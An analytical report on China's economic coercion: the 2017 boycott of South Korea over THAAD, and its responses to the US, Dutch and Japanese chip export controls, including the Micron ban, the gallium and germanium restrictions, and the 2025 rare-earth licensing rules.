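The Hyundai figure, which Pak cites as the cost of the coercion in 2017, is a forecast. Customs Today, a trade news site, reported that it included losses of 7.1 trillion won from tourism and about 1.4 trillion from goods, mainly cosmetics and food. Entertainment, the industry that China targeted first, was expected to lose very little, at most 10 billion won. The assumption about tourists was too optimistic, as Chinese arrivals from March to October fell by about 60 per cent, from 6 million to 2.4 million. The forecast for goods may have been too pessimistic, since Korean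 cosmetics exports to China grew by 30 per cent in 2017, to $3.47 billion. Bark thinks they would have grown even more without the dispute.

The institute estimated China's own loss at 1.1 trillion won, or 0.01 per cent of its GDP. Nearly all of this (1.04 trillion) came from an assumed 20 per cent fall in Korean travellers to China, which was close to the actual fall in 2017. South Korea's forecast loss was about eight times China's in won, but fifty times China's as a share of GDP because China's economy is so much larger.

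The Budget Office based its estimate on actual arrivals. South Korea received 3.29 million fewer Chinese visitors in the first nine months of 2017 than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Damage from China's ban on South Korean tours*. The estimate implies average spending of about 2.3 million won ($2,070) per missing visitor. Shops accounted for 4.9 trillion won of the estimated loss and hotels for 1.1 trillion. The office acknowledged that visitors from other Asian countries had probably made up part of the loss. It also attributed every missing visitor to the dispute, including those missing in January and February, before the tour ban.

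The Bank of Korea's two figures differ because the bank made them at different times and by different methods. Its research director, Chang Min, gave the 0.2-point forecast on 13 April, when the tour ban was four weeks old, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's anger over THAAD missile shield will hit South Korea's economic growth* (2017). In October Chang expected the end of the retaliation to add 0.1 points to growth in 2018, according to Kim and Kim (2017) of Reuters. *South Korea's GDP Drops as Spat With China Over THAAD Dampens Tourism* (Xu, 2017) reported that by December the bank expected 4 million fewer visitors for the year and valued each at $1,300. The total, $5.2 billion, is about 0.35 per cent of GDP at the Hyundai institute's ratio of money to GDP, well above the April forecast even though it covers only tourism. The bank's value per visitor is lower than the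 Budget Office's because it measures value added rather than spending. When a tourist buys an imported handbag in a duty-free shop, most of the price presumably goes abroad and adds nothing to Korean GDP.

The December estimate of the tourism damage, about a third of a per cent of GDP, is therefore the best one. Chinese arrivals for the whole of 2017 fell by 48 per cent, to 4.17 million, close to what the bank had expected. South Korea's economy still grew by 3.1 per cent that year, exceeding 3 per cent for the first time in three years, according to JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency.

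The damage to Lotte was far more severe. Sales at its Chinese supermarkets fell by 76.9 per cent in 2017, and profits at its duty-free business in Korea, which had depended on Chinese tourists, fell by more than 99 per cent. Estimates of the group's total losses range from $1.78 billion for 2017 (Asan Forum) to $2.2 billion (Jamestown Foundation).

### Chips and other goods that China spared

South Korea sold China $39.35 billion worth of chips in 2017, 62.4 per cent more than in 2016, according to customs data in Customs Today's *Semiconductor exports hit record high in 2017* (2018). The Asan Forum states that these exports "more than doubled", which the customs data contradict. Much of the increase came from soaring memory prices, so it is a poor measure of how many chips China bought. But other customers paid the higher prices too, and Korean chip exports to all countries rose by 60.2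 per cent, slightly less than exports to China. These figures show no sign that China limited its purchases of Korean chips.

Chips account for most of the 14.2 per cent growth in Korean exports to China in 2017, which commentators often cite as proof that the boycott barely affected trade. The French Embassy in Korea's *Net rebond du commerce extérieur coréen en 2017* (2018) puts Korea's total exports at $574 billion and China's share at 24.8 per cent. Exports to China therefore rose from about $125 billion to $142 billion, and chips made up about $15 billion of the $18 billion increase. Korea's other exports to China grew by less than 3 per cent, while its non-chip exports to the world grew by about 9 per cent. Both the boycott and stronger Chinese competitors, as with cars, may have contributed to that gap.

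China is usually said to have spared chips because its electronics firms needed them, along with Korean display panels, and had few other suppliers. Chinese tourists could go to Japan or Vietnam, and Lotte's customers could shop elsewhere. The Asan Forum calls this a difference in "exit costs", meaning what each side loses when a transaction stops. Beijing picked trades in which Korean sellers would lose far more than Chinese buyers. One Korean industry source told Customs Today that a complete boycott would be "suicidal" for China, given its reliance on manufacturing.

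Lotte was the company Beijing most wanted to punish. While its supermarkets were closing, its chemicals division, which supplies Chinese manufacturers, grew modestly in China. Both businesses had the same owner, so the chemicals division probably fared better because Chinese industry needed its products.

Electric-car batteries complicate the explanation because they are also an industrial input, yet China denied purchase subsidies to cars with Samsung or LG batteries. This halved the two companies' market shares and almost stopped their Chinese factories. The link to THAAD is uncertain because China had already refused subsidies to several such cars earlier in 2016, saying that battery makers must have run factories in China for a year. Samsung and LG met that condition in October 2016, but cars with their batteries still got no subsidies. China had its own battery makers, and the exclusion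 helped two of them dominate the market. An input therefore seems to be protected when it has no substitute. When China restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron in 2023, Samsung and SK Hynix were available as alternative suppliers.

China also left South Korea's financial markets alone, which the needs of Chinese factories cannot explain. In early 2016 China held about 18 per cent of South Korea's public debt, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and could have disrupted those markets by selling it. The foundation suggests that Beijing held back for fear of driving Seoul away entirely, especially with a presidential election approaching. The same caution may partly explain why China did not target chips.

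### The October 2017 settlement

Park lost office in a corruption scandal, and Moon Jae-in, who had opposed THAAD, won the May 2017 election. In June, Moon suspended further deployment for a review. The suspension might have become a success for Beijing, but North Korea tested another nuclear weapon on 3 September, and Moon responded by speeding up the installation of more launchers (ISDP, *THAAD on the Korean Peninsula*, 2017). The full battery was in place by autumn.

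Diplomats from the two countries then negotiated a settlement. According to APLN's *Controversy Over "Three Noes" on THAAD and National Interest*, China reportedly began by asking for the immediate removal of THAAD but did not get it. On 30 October the South Korean foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that Seoul was not considering any more THAAD batteries, would not join an American-led missile-defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. These statements became known as the "three noes". The next day the two governments announced that they would normalise relations.

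Seoul and Beijing disagreed from the start about what Kang's words meant. Asia Times quoted Kang as telling lawmakers what Seoul was "not considering", which describes a current policy and leaves room to change it. China's foreign ministry called the same statements "pledges", according to China Daily's *China values ROK pledges on THAAD deployment* (2017). The joint announcement did not mention the economic measures, since China had never admitted to them. Korean negotiators reported only that China had assured them South Koreans would soon feel a warmer atmosphere.

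The restrictions eased slowly and unevenly. A group of 32 tourists left for Seoul on 2 December 2017, the first such tour since March, on terms that excluded cruises, charter flights and Lotte's shops. Later that month, according to Quartz, Korean media reported that China had banned group tours again. Chinese arrivals recovered to about 6 million in 2019, still roughly a quarter below the 2016 level.

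Lotte gave up its Chinese supermarkets in October 2018, a year after the settlement, although China later let it resume building a leisure complex. The entertainment limits lasted at least until late 2019. By 2018 their enforcement varied by province, so agents could easily book Korean acts in Guangzhou but not in Shanghai. Korean game developers had not received any new licences since March 2017. China could keep these limits without openly violating the settlement because it had never announced them.

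### Whether the coercion failed

China failed on the main issue, since South Korea kept the missile system that had set off the dispute. Pak quotes the analysts Bonnie Glaser and Lisa Collins, who judged that China had failed because it restored normal relations even though Seoul refused to remove THAAD. They added that it was too early to call the campaign a total failure. The case for partial success rests on the three noes. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Xi obtained reassurance that South Korea would keep its distance from a regional missile-defence network and from a possible coalition against China. If China's real motive was fear of encirclement, that reassurance mattered more than the removal of one THAAD battery.

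How much the noes mattered depends on what Seoul would have done without them. Moon's defenders said the noes restated long-standing policy, and the Jamestown Foundation agrees that South Korea had always been wary of regional missile defence and closer security ties with Japan. Moon also wanted China's help with North Korea, so he had reason for restraint even without a boycott. Troy Stangarone (2019) of KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea, reviewed the noes after two years and concluded that they had not mattered much. In June 2019 Moon even agreed to take part in America's Indo-Pacific Strategy, which Beijing regarded as an attempt to contain China.

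China kept trying to enforce the limits that Seoul had stated in 2017. In July 2022, when a new South Korean government was seeking more protection against North Korea, a Chinese spokesman publicly urged it to honour the 2017 promise, according to Korea Pro's *Mad about THAAD* (2022). China had gained a commitment that it could invoke against later governments, though probably not one that could bind them. The evidence supports calling the boycott a partial success, though a modest one. It did not reverse the policy, but it made Seoul publicly state limits that it might otherwise have left vague.

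The boycott lost China goodwill in South Korea. In polls that Pak cites, the share of South Koreans who saw China as a reliable future partner fell from 33 per cent in 2016 to about 14 per cent in 2019. Moon announced a "New Southern Policy" in November 2017 to raise trade with South-East Asia to the level of trade with China. Korean companies were already moving factories to Vietnam and India, which Bark attributes mainly to rising Chinese wages and later to American tariffs on Chinese goods, so the boycott was probably only part of the reason.

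## China's answer to the first allied chip controls, 2022–2024

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China, three months after the United States had imposed its own limits. This episode comes closest to an output cap, because two producer states joined a restriction on chip technology that the United States had designed and China opposed. China threatened both countries, but over the next two years it acted mainly against the United States. It partially banned the memory maker Micron and banned sales to Americans of several metals that electronics makers need.

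### The order of events

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the software, parts and machines for making them. Earlier American controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military users, but these applied to the whole country. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, the threshold for processors was the 16-nanometre generation. Chinese factories could no longer buy American tools to make chips of that generation or newer.

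The American limits would have achieved little if Chinese factories could buy similar machines elsewhere. Nordin (2023), in *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions*, identifies five companies that dominate the equipment market. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron) and one is Dutch (ASML). Washington therefore spent the winter negotiating with Tokyo and The Hague. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in January 2023, but they did not publish its terms.

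On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the Netherlands would control exports of some deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before the extreme-ultraviolet ones that China had been unable to buy since 2019. Later that month Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, including machines that etch, clean and coat wafers.

The Netherlands and Japan both had to go beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use items. The Dutch relied on an EU provision that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used a trade law whose stated aims, which include peace and security, are broad enough that the government did not have to say whom the controls targeted.

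Neither ally named China. Schreinemacher's letter mentioned neither China nor the United States, and Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Tokyo did "not have one particular country in mind". Japan's controls covered exports to every destination. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* interprets the neutral wording as a probable attempt to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Beijing still understood that it was the target, and formally asked the Dutch not to "follow the abuse of export control measures by certain countries". But the neutral wording may have made it easier for China to limit its response to verbal protests.

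| Date | United States, Netherlands and Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts AI chips and chipmaking tools | Protests, and later files a WTO complaint against the United States |
| November–December 2022 | Washington negotiates with its allies | Xi invites the Dutch prime minister to Beijing; the foreign minister lobbies South Korea |
| January 2023 | The three governments reportedly reach a deal | Accuses Washington of "technology hegemony" |
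| March 2023 | The Hague and Tokyo announce controls | Complains to The Hague, threatens both allies, and opens a review of Micron |
| April 2023 | Washington asks Seoul to keep Korean firms from replacing Micron | Warns Japan's foreign minister; raises the three-way deal at the WTO |
| May 2023 | | Tells operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron |
| July–August 2023 | Japan's controls take effect | Announces licences for gallium and germanium, which start on 1 August |
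| September 2023 | Dutch controls take effect | Approves the first gallium and germanium licences |
| Summer 2024 | Washington presses both allies to tighten their controls | Threatens Japan with severe retaliation if it does |
| December 2024 | Washington widens its chip controls | Bans sales of several minerals to the United States |

By the spring of 2023, Chinese antitrust officials were also delaying or blocking essentially every chip merger that involved an American company. CSIS calls China's initial response to the October 2022 controls muted and says one reason is that China had already decided in 2018 to replace American technology, when US sanctions nearly bankrupted the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Much of what Beijing might have done in response was therefore already under way.

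### The Micron ban

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, notified Micron that it was reviewing the security of the company's products. Seven weeks later it said it had found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks. Fortune's *China says U.S. chipmaker Micron's products pose 'significant security risks'* (2023) reported that the regulator told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. In Chinese law this category includes important telecoms, energy and financial networks. The regulator cited dangers to national security but did not identify a flaw in any product.

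Micron was a convenient target. It was the last big memory maker based in the United States, and it did relatively little manufacturing in China, so a ban threatened few Chinese jobs. Chinese buyers could turn to Samsung and SK Hynix. Micron had also been in conflict with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese competitor that obtained its technology through theft. According to the China specialist Graham Webster, cited by CSIS, Chinese commentators often described Micron as particularly unfriendly.

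Estimates of the revenue at stake differ because they measure different things. CSIS estimated that Micron could lose $3.3 billion a year if China shut it out of the market entirely. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) identifies about half of the revenue from customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong as at risk. Those customers provided about a quarter of Micron's worldwide revenue. An eighth of its revenue that quarter was about $470 million, after a slump in memory prices had already more than halved its sales.

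The damage went beyond the customers covered by the order. Micron's managers said infrastructure operators and government representatives had contacted several of its customers, including phone makers, about their future use of Micron chips. A phone maker could still buy from Micron, but it might worry about losing a state-owned telecoms company as a customer. A narrow published ban can therefore discourage some purchases it doesn't prohibit, much as a broad informal ban would.

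In June 2023, less than a month after the ban, Micron tried to protect its position by announcing an investment of about $600 million in its packaging plant in Xi'an. China did not lift the ban. Micron's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to American regulators, reported that the ban had hurt its business mainly in Chinese data centres and networking. Total revenue was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier because the memory market had begun to recover.

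In October 2025 Micron was planning to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025). TechInformed reported that Micron would still sell to Chinese car and phone makers, and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them Lenovo. The company kept its Xi'an plant and its customer laboratories in three Chinese cities, according to Micron's *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025).

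Mainland China still brought in $3.4 billion in Micron's last fiscal year, about as much as CSIS had thought the company might lose in 2023. The ban therefore closed off one kind of customer while other sales to China held up or grew. AI demand has since made the loss easier to bear. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.46 billion for the quarter that ended in May 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. The same ban would have hurt a company much more if its other markets had been shrinking.

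China gained little from Washington, which kept and expanded its controls, but Chinese memory makers may have benefited. Liu (2026) reports in *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge* that CXMT and YMTC are gaining market share in ordinary memory, though foreign companies still dominate high-bandwidth memory. The ban can explain only part of this rise, because a worldwide memory shortage has given buyers reason to try any supplier.

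### The American request to South Korea

In April 2023, a month before the ban, the United States asked South Korea to urge its chipmakers not to fill the gap if China excluded Micron. The Financial Times first reported the request, citing four people familiar with the talks, and Reuters relayed the report as President Yoon Suk Yeol was preparing for a state visit to Washington. Hwang and Jang (2023), in *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers*, called it the first known case of Washington asking an ally for a specific action of this kind.

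The request addressed a weakness of any coalition whose members China can punish one at a time. Each order Micron lost was a possible sale for Samsung or SK Hynix, so China could hurt an American company with little harm to itself and benefit South Korea, which had not joined the equipment controls. CSIS suggests that Beijing may have meant the Micron case to encourage Seoul to stay out.

South Korea had reason to fear both the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix owned factories in China worth tens of billions of dollars and needed American permission to bring advanced equipment into them. Chinese export controls prevented the two firms from moving their existing machines out. But the American controls of October 2022 had also set back their Chinese rivals, and both companies' shares rose in the days that followed.

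### Gallium, germanium and graphite

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium products from 1 August. Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride handle radio signals and high power better than silicon does, and data centres use gallium nitride chips in their power supplies. The processors in AI accelerators are mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would probably affect radar, phones and power equipment first. Germanium's uses include infrared lenses, optical fibre and silicon-germanium chips (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025).

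Nordin wrote in 2023 that China produced about 98 per cent of the world's gallium and 68 per cent of its germanium. Other countries can produce both metals, but profit margins are thin and new capacity takes years to build. The gallium market is also tiny, at less than 1,000 tonnes a year.

Officially, the licences applied to all countries and served national security. A foreign ministry spokesman compared them to European controls on dual-use goods. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, linked them to Washington's chip restrictions and warned that they were only a beginning. A Chinese chip analyst told China Daily that they might be a countermeasure to the American-led controls. Mondaq's *China Places Export Controls On Raw Materials Used In Semiconductor Manufacturing* also describes them as a response to controls by the United States and its allies. The timing does not show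 which government China had in mind, because Japan's rules took effect that same July and Washington had just signalled that it would tighten its own.

An exporter applies to MOFCOM's provincial office for a licence under the Export Control Law. The application includes the contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents that identify the importer and final user and certify how they will use the metal. MOFCOM may consult other departments before it decides. Chinese officials can also learn from the applications in detail which foreign factories depend on the metal, which would help them if they later wanted to choose a target.

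Foreign buyers stocked up before the deadline. Global Times, citing Chinese customs data, reported that gallium exports reached 7.58 tonnes in July 2023, almost five times the June figure, and fell to zero in August. By 21 September MOFCOM had approved some applications, according to Xinhua (2023), and it went on to approve most of the early ones. This first interruption was therefore short, and it mainly showed that China could stop shipments at any time.

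Later in 2023 China also tightened its controls on graphite. It mines about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, which battery makers need for electric cars, so the controls worried carmakers more than chipmakers. By September 2024 China required export licences for antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and some semiconductors.

### The December 2024 ban on sales to the United States

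On 3 December 2024 MOFCOM announced that it would in principle refuse licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials going to the United States. It also tightened checks on graphite and banned the sale of any dual-use item to American military users. Washington had widened its chip controls the day before (Caras y Caretas, *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto*, 2026). In *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole call the order unprecedented because it explicitly named the United States as its target.

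Chinese and American statistics differ on when direct sales of unprocessed gallium to the United States ended. Chinese customs data show almost none since 2023. American data show imports from China continuing until March 2025, followed by one shipment of about three kilograms in July. Shipments through third countries could explain some of the difference. One American company reported in 2025 that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials to get it past customs.

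American buyers found other suppliers of gallium. Total US imports rose in 2025, while China's share fell from about 38 per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent. Most of the rest came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, none of which produces new gallium. Their plants recover it from chip-factory waste, so the gallium they sell probably came from China originally.

The ban also appears to have hurt countries it did not name. Powers-Riggs and colleagues report that China's total exports of unprocessed gallium fell by 94 per cent in 2025. According to China's own figures, almost none of these exports went to the United States in 2024, so nearly all of the fall must have been in sales to other countries. One likely reason is that Chinese officials feared those buyers would resell the metal to Americans. China still allowed some exports of more highly processed gallium products.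 AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for customers in the United States.

The price of gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025. The price inside China barely changed, which gives Chinese manufacturers an advantage over foreign ones. Even at the record price, gallium costs little compared with the products that depend on it, though that is little help to manufacturers that cannot obtain any. A THAAD battery, the missile-defence system that led to China's boycott of South Korea, contains about 77 kilograms, worth around $142,000.

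### A suspension that can be reversed

On 9 November 2025, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce that also covered the rare-earth licences introduced in 2025. The suspension did not cover the prohibition on sales to American military users, as Pillsbury explains, and exporters still needed an ordinary licence for every other buyer. In its summary of the truce, the White House had described a broader concession, with general licences that would in effect remove all the controls China had imposed since 2023.

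By May 2026, gallium exports to the United States had not meaningfully resumed. Powers-Riggs and colleagues consider a backlog of applications, concern about military use, and a wish to favour Chinese manufacturers or keep bargaining power as possible explanations. The longer the delay lasts, the less convincing the backlog explanation becomes. It also fits poorly with AXT's experience, because overworked officials would presumably have been slow with Asian and European applications too. AXT said that officials treat its American customers as dual-use buyers, which fits a concern about military use but could also be a convenient pretext for keeping bargaining power.

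The United States has few quick alternatives. New gallium plants with American government funding will not run at full capacity before mid-2027. Buying minerals for a planned $12 billion stockpile could push prices up further, because the market is already short. Recycling helps, but Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, says a lack of scrap is limiting its growth.

On 24 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the suspension of its critical minerals export ban by only two months, to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the new date roughly matched the end of the tariff truce. Days before the extension, Washington had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in data centres abroad, and China had warned of countermeasures, according to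 The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Each short extension gives Beijing another chance to link the minerals to American chip policy.

### What China did to the Netherlands and Japan

By comparison, China did very little to the Netherlands and Japan. Its ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper in March 2023 that the controls would have consequences and that China "won't just swallow this". A foreign ministry spokeswoman threatened both countries with retaliation. In April, Foreign Minister Qin Gang reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once crippled Japan's chip industry and told him Japan should not "help a villain do evil". At the WTO, Chinese officials called for closer scrutiny of the three-way deal, but China filed its formal complaint only against the United States.

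China alternated its threats with friendly overtures, especially to the Dutch. In May 2023 Han Zheng, a senior Chinese leader, met Prime Minister Mark Rutte and representatives of ASML. The Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang called the Netherlands China's "priority partner" in the European Union. Nordin sees these contacts as attempts to soften the Dutch rules before they took effect in September.

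Dutch and Japanese buyers needed licences for gallium and germanium, but so did other foreign buyers, and there is no sign that MOFCOM treated them worse than the rest before 2025. China banned Japanese seafood in August 2023, citing the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and no good evidence connects the ban to chips.

ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two companies with the most to fear, both reported large increases in Chinese sales after October 2022, according to Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*. Chinese factories were buying older machines, which the controls still allowed, before further limits could stop them. The Netherlands and Japan therefore lost some sales of advanced machines by joining the restrictions, but hardly anything through Chinese retaliation. China failed to prevent either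 country's controls from taking effect.

### The 2024 threat to Japan

In the summer of 2024, the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their chip controls, which were looser than its own. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still repair restricted machines that Chinese customers already owned, but American firms could not. The United States was also preparing new limits on high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment, and it wanted both allies to match them.

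Leonard and colleagues reported in September that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals, though the reporters' sources did not say that Chinese officials had specifically threatened carmakers. Toyota had good reason to worry after the rare-earth halt of 2010 and the new graphite controls. The company also had influence over chip policy, in part because it had invested in a new TSMC factory in Japan.

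The report relied on anonymous sources, and China's foreign ministry responded only that it opposed attempts to draw other countries into a technology blockade. Still, the account is plausible, and it describes a kind of private pressure that is rarely documented. It also shows how a threat against one industry can spread to another. Tokyo Electron would have lost sales under tighter controls, but the most prominent warning came from a carmaker that sold no chip equipment.

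Washington tried to reduce the fear by working with Tokyo on a plan to secure enough critical minerals, and American officials were confident of a deal by the end of the year. Washington also had its own threat, the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made anywhere in the world with even a small amount of American technology. It could have used the rule to control Tokyo Electron's sales directly. American officials had not invoked it against Japan, but they did not rule it out.

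Tokyo kept the 23 controls it had adopted in 2023, so the threat did not reverse its policy, but it may have delayed the next step. At the time of the report, Japan had not agreed to limit repairs, while the Dutch were already planning to restrict some servicing. Tokyo also had commercial reasons to wait, its prime minister was about to resign, and an American election was two months away. No available evidence separates the effect of the threat from these other reasons.

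### Why China held back

China probably spared Dutch and Japanese toolmakers mainly because its chip factories needed their machines. In 2021 China was the world's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment, with 26 per cent of demand. Industry executives told CSIS in 2023 that they doubted Chinese toolmakers could supply even 5 per cent of the market at the 28-nanometre generation within three years. China could still buy older machines and get its existing ones repaired, but retaliation could have put both at risk.

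China also left other Dutch and Japanese exports alone, which this need does not directly explain. In 2017 it had bought Korean chips while forcing Lotte's supermarkets to close, and it could have blocked Dutch food without affecting any chip factory. China may have held back because The Hague and Tokyo could have answered a boycott by restricting more machines or ending repairs, as Washington was already urging them to do. South Korea, by contrast, could hardly have withheld memory chips, its most important export to China.

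China may have courted the allies because it hoped to divide them from the United States. Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, argued in 2023 that China should first remove American equipment from its production lines, buying from US allies where no Chinese product existed, and replace the allies' equipment only later. Punishing the Netherlands or Japan would have disrupted such a plan and pushed both governments closer to the United States. But restraint was also risky. CSIS thinks China's threats were really meant for South Korea, Germany and the European Union, which had not yet joined the controls. Seeing the Netherlands and Japan escape almost unharmed could have persuaded them that joining was safe.

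China may also have been saving its strongest measures to deter further restrictions, since it would have had little left to threaten once it had used them. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China so that its ability to cut them off would serve as a deterrent. The events of 2024 fit this explanation well. Chinese officials threatened to retaliate against Japan if it tightened its controls, and China replaced its gallium licensing with a ban on sales to American buyers one day after Washington tightened its own.

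Deterrence is hard to test, however, because almost any inaction can be described afterwards as holding something in reserve. By the end of 2024 China had carried out a conditional threat only against the United States, its main rival and the country that devised the controls. There is stronger independent evidence that China needed foreign tools, since its factories were buying them and its own toolmakers were weak. This need best explains China's restraint in 2023. It is likely to weaken as China stockpiles machines and learns to build its own, which will leave China with less to lose by punishing the countries that sell them.

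## Rare-earth licences that reach foreign chipmakers, and the listing of Taiwanese firms, 2025–2026

In 2025 China extended its mineral controls from gallium and germanium to rare earths. In October it also claimed the right to license goods that foreign factories make with small amounts of Chinese material. A truce with Washington suspended the October rules before their main clauses took effect, but earlier licence requirements stayed in force. Taiwan put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its export blacklist in June 2025, following the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in restricting chip technology for China. Less than a month later, China barred eight Taiwanese entities, none of which makes chips, from buying its dual-use goods.

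### The April 2025 licences

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) took effect the day it was issued, so foreign buyers could not stock up beforehand, as they had with gallium in July 2023. The licences apply to every destination, and China's stated reasons are national security and non-proliferation. But China was also in a tariff war with the United States that year, in which duties at one point passed 100 per cent, according to Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*.

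The controls cover the metals and their alloys, oxides and compounds, along with two manufactured goods that matter to the chip industry. One is the sputtering target, a plate of material whose atoms a machine knocks loose to form a thin film on a wafer. In its reference customs codes, MOFCOM places these targets partly under the heading for chipmaking machinery. The other is the strong permanent magnet, made either of samarium and cobalt or of neodymium with some terbium or dysprosium. Chipmaking machines use these magnets in the motors that position wafers.

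Under the 2025 announcement, customs officers who doubt an exporter's declaration may hold the goods until they have settled the matter. This gives a published basis for delays like the slow inspections that Japanese importers complained of in 2010, which Beijing never acknowledged as a restriction.

Electronic components and products that contain the magnets are exempt, according to Pillsbury. A Chinese factory can therefore build a controlled magnet into an electronic component and export the component freely, while a foreign competitor needs a licence to buy the magnet. Like the low domestic price of gallium, this favours manufacturing in China.

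The effect on supply is clearest in yttrium, which protects turbine blades in power plants and aircraft engines. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide have fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average, according to Bloomberg figures in UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. A tonne costs about $1.15 million in Europe, roughly 125 times the Chinese price of $9,144. Before the licences, the two prices were nearly the same. China has sent Japan very little this year, but the European price suggests that other buyers are short too. Lynas, the Australian company that Japan financed after 2010, does not plan to start producing yttrium in Malaysia until 2028.

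### The October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods

Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued on 9 October, companies outside mainland China would have needed Beijing's permission to ship certain goods to one another. The Chinese term for "foreign" includes Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, so a Taiwanese supplier would have needed a permit to sell to a Korean factory. The notice covers three classes of goods:

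- magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing the magnets, made abroad, if certain Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value;
- listed materials and goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets;
- listed materials and goods made in China that a foreign owner wants to send on to another country.

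The last of these rules took effect immediately, and the other two were to start on 1 December. China's December 2024 ban on mineral sales to the United States had already covered Chinese goods that passed through third countries. The October notice went much further by also covering goods made abroad, whatever their destination.

In the Chinese original, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the rule on Chinese technology covers goods made with that technology even if they contain no Chinese rare earths. The law firm White & Case reads it the same way in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, but the English translation seems to require both the technology and Chinese rare earths. This matters to countries trying to replace Chinese supplies, because a refinery abroad that used Chinese separation technology would need Beijing's approval to export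 listed metals even if all its ore came from Australia.

The 0.1 per cent threshold depends on this ratio:

share = value of the listed Chinese rare earths in the item ÷ value of the whole item.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a motor worth $2,000 and sells it to a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines. The motor's magnets contain $6 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The motor is a listed item because it is a part that contains such magnets, and the dysprosium makes up 0.3 per cent of its value, three times the threshold. The Japanese company would therefore have to apply to MOFCOM for a permit, and the Chinese version of its documents would be definitive. It would also have to give the Dutch buyer a statement of the Chinese rare-earth share. If the dysprosium came from another country and nobody had used Chinese technology to produce it or the magnets, the company would not need a permit.

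The finished machine would probably fall outside the rule, because a machine that sold for $100 million would have to contain $100,000 worth of the listed rare earths to reach the threshold. The Dutch company could therefore export it without asking Beijing, provided it could get the motor. Finished chips are not on the list either, because the entry for parts and modules covers those with magnets, not films deposited from sputtering targets. The rules would affect a chipmaker when it bought targets, motors and spare parts.

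MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users and for buyers on its export control list or watchlist, including subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares. Exporters sending goods for medical emergencies or disaster relief would only have to notify the ministry by email within ten working days.

Under a separate clause for advanced chips, MOFCOM would decide case by case on goods for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same applied to the equipment and materials for making those chips, and to research on AI with potential military uses. Today's AI accelerators fall well within the limit for logic chips. The 256-layer limit refers to flash memory, used for storage. The high-bandwidth memory in an accelerator has far fewer layers, so the limit does not obviously cover it, although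 its makers would still have needed permits for listed inputs.

Under case-by-case review, officials could approve or refuse any application. They could have treated TSMC and Samsung differently, or allowed supplies to both until a dispute arose. Geopolitechs, a site on technology policy, notes that the chip thresholds closely resemble those in American controls on China. SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* reported that MOFCOM defended the rules as common international practice and said they covered a limited range of goods and would come with easier licensing.

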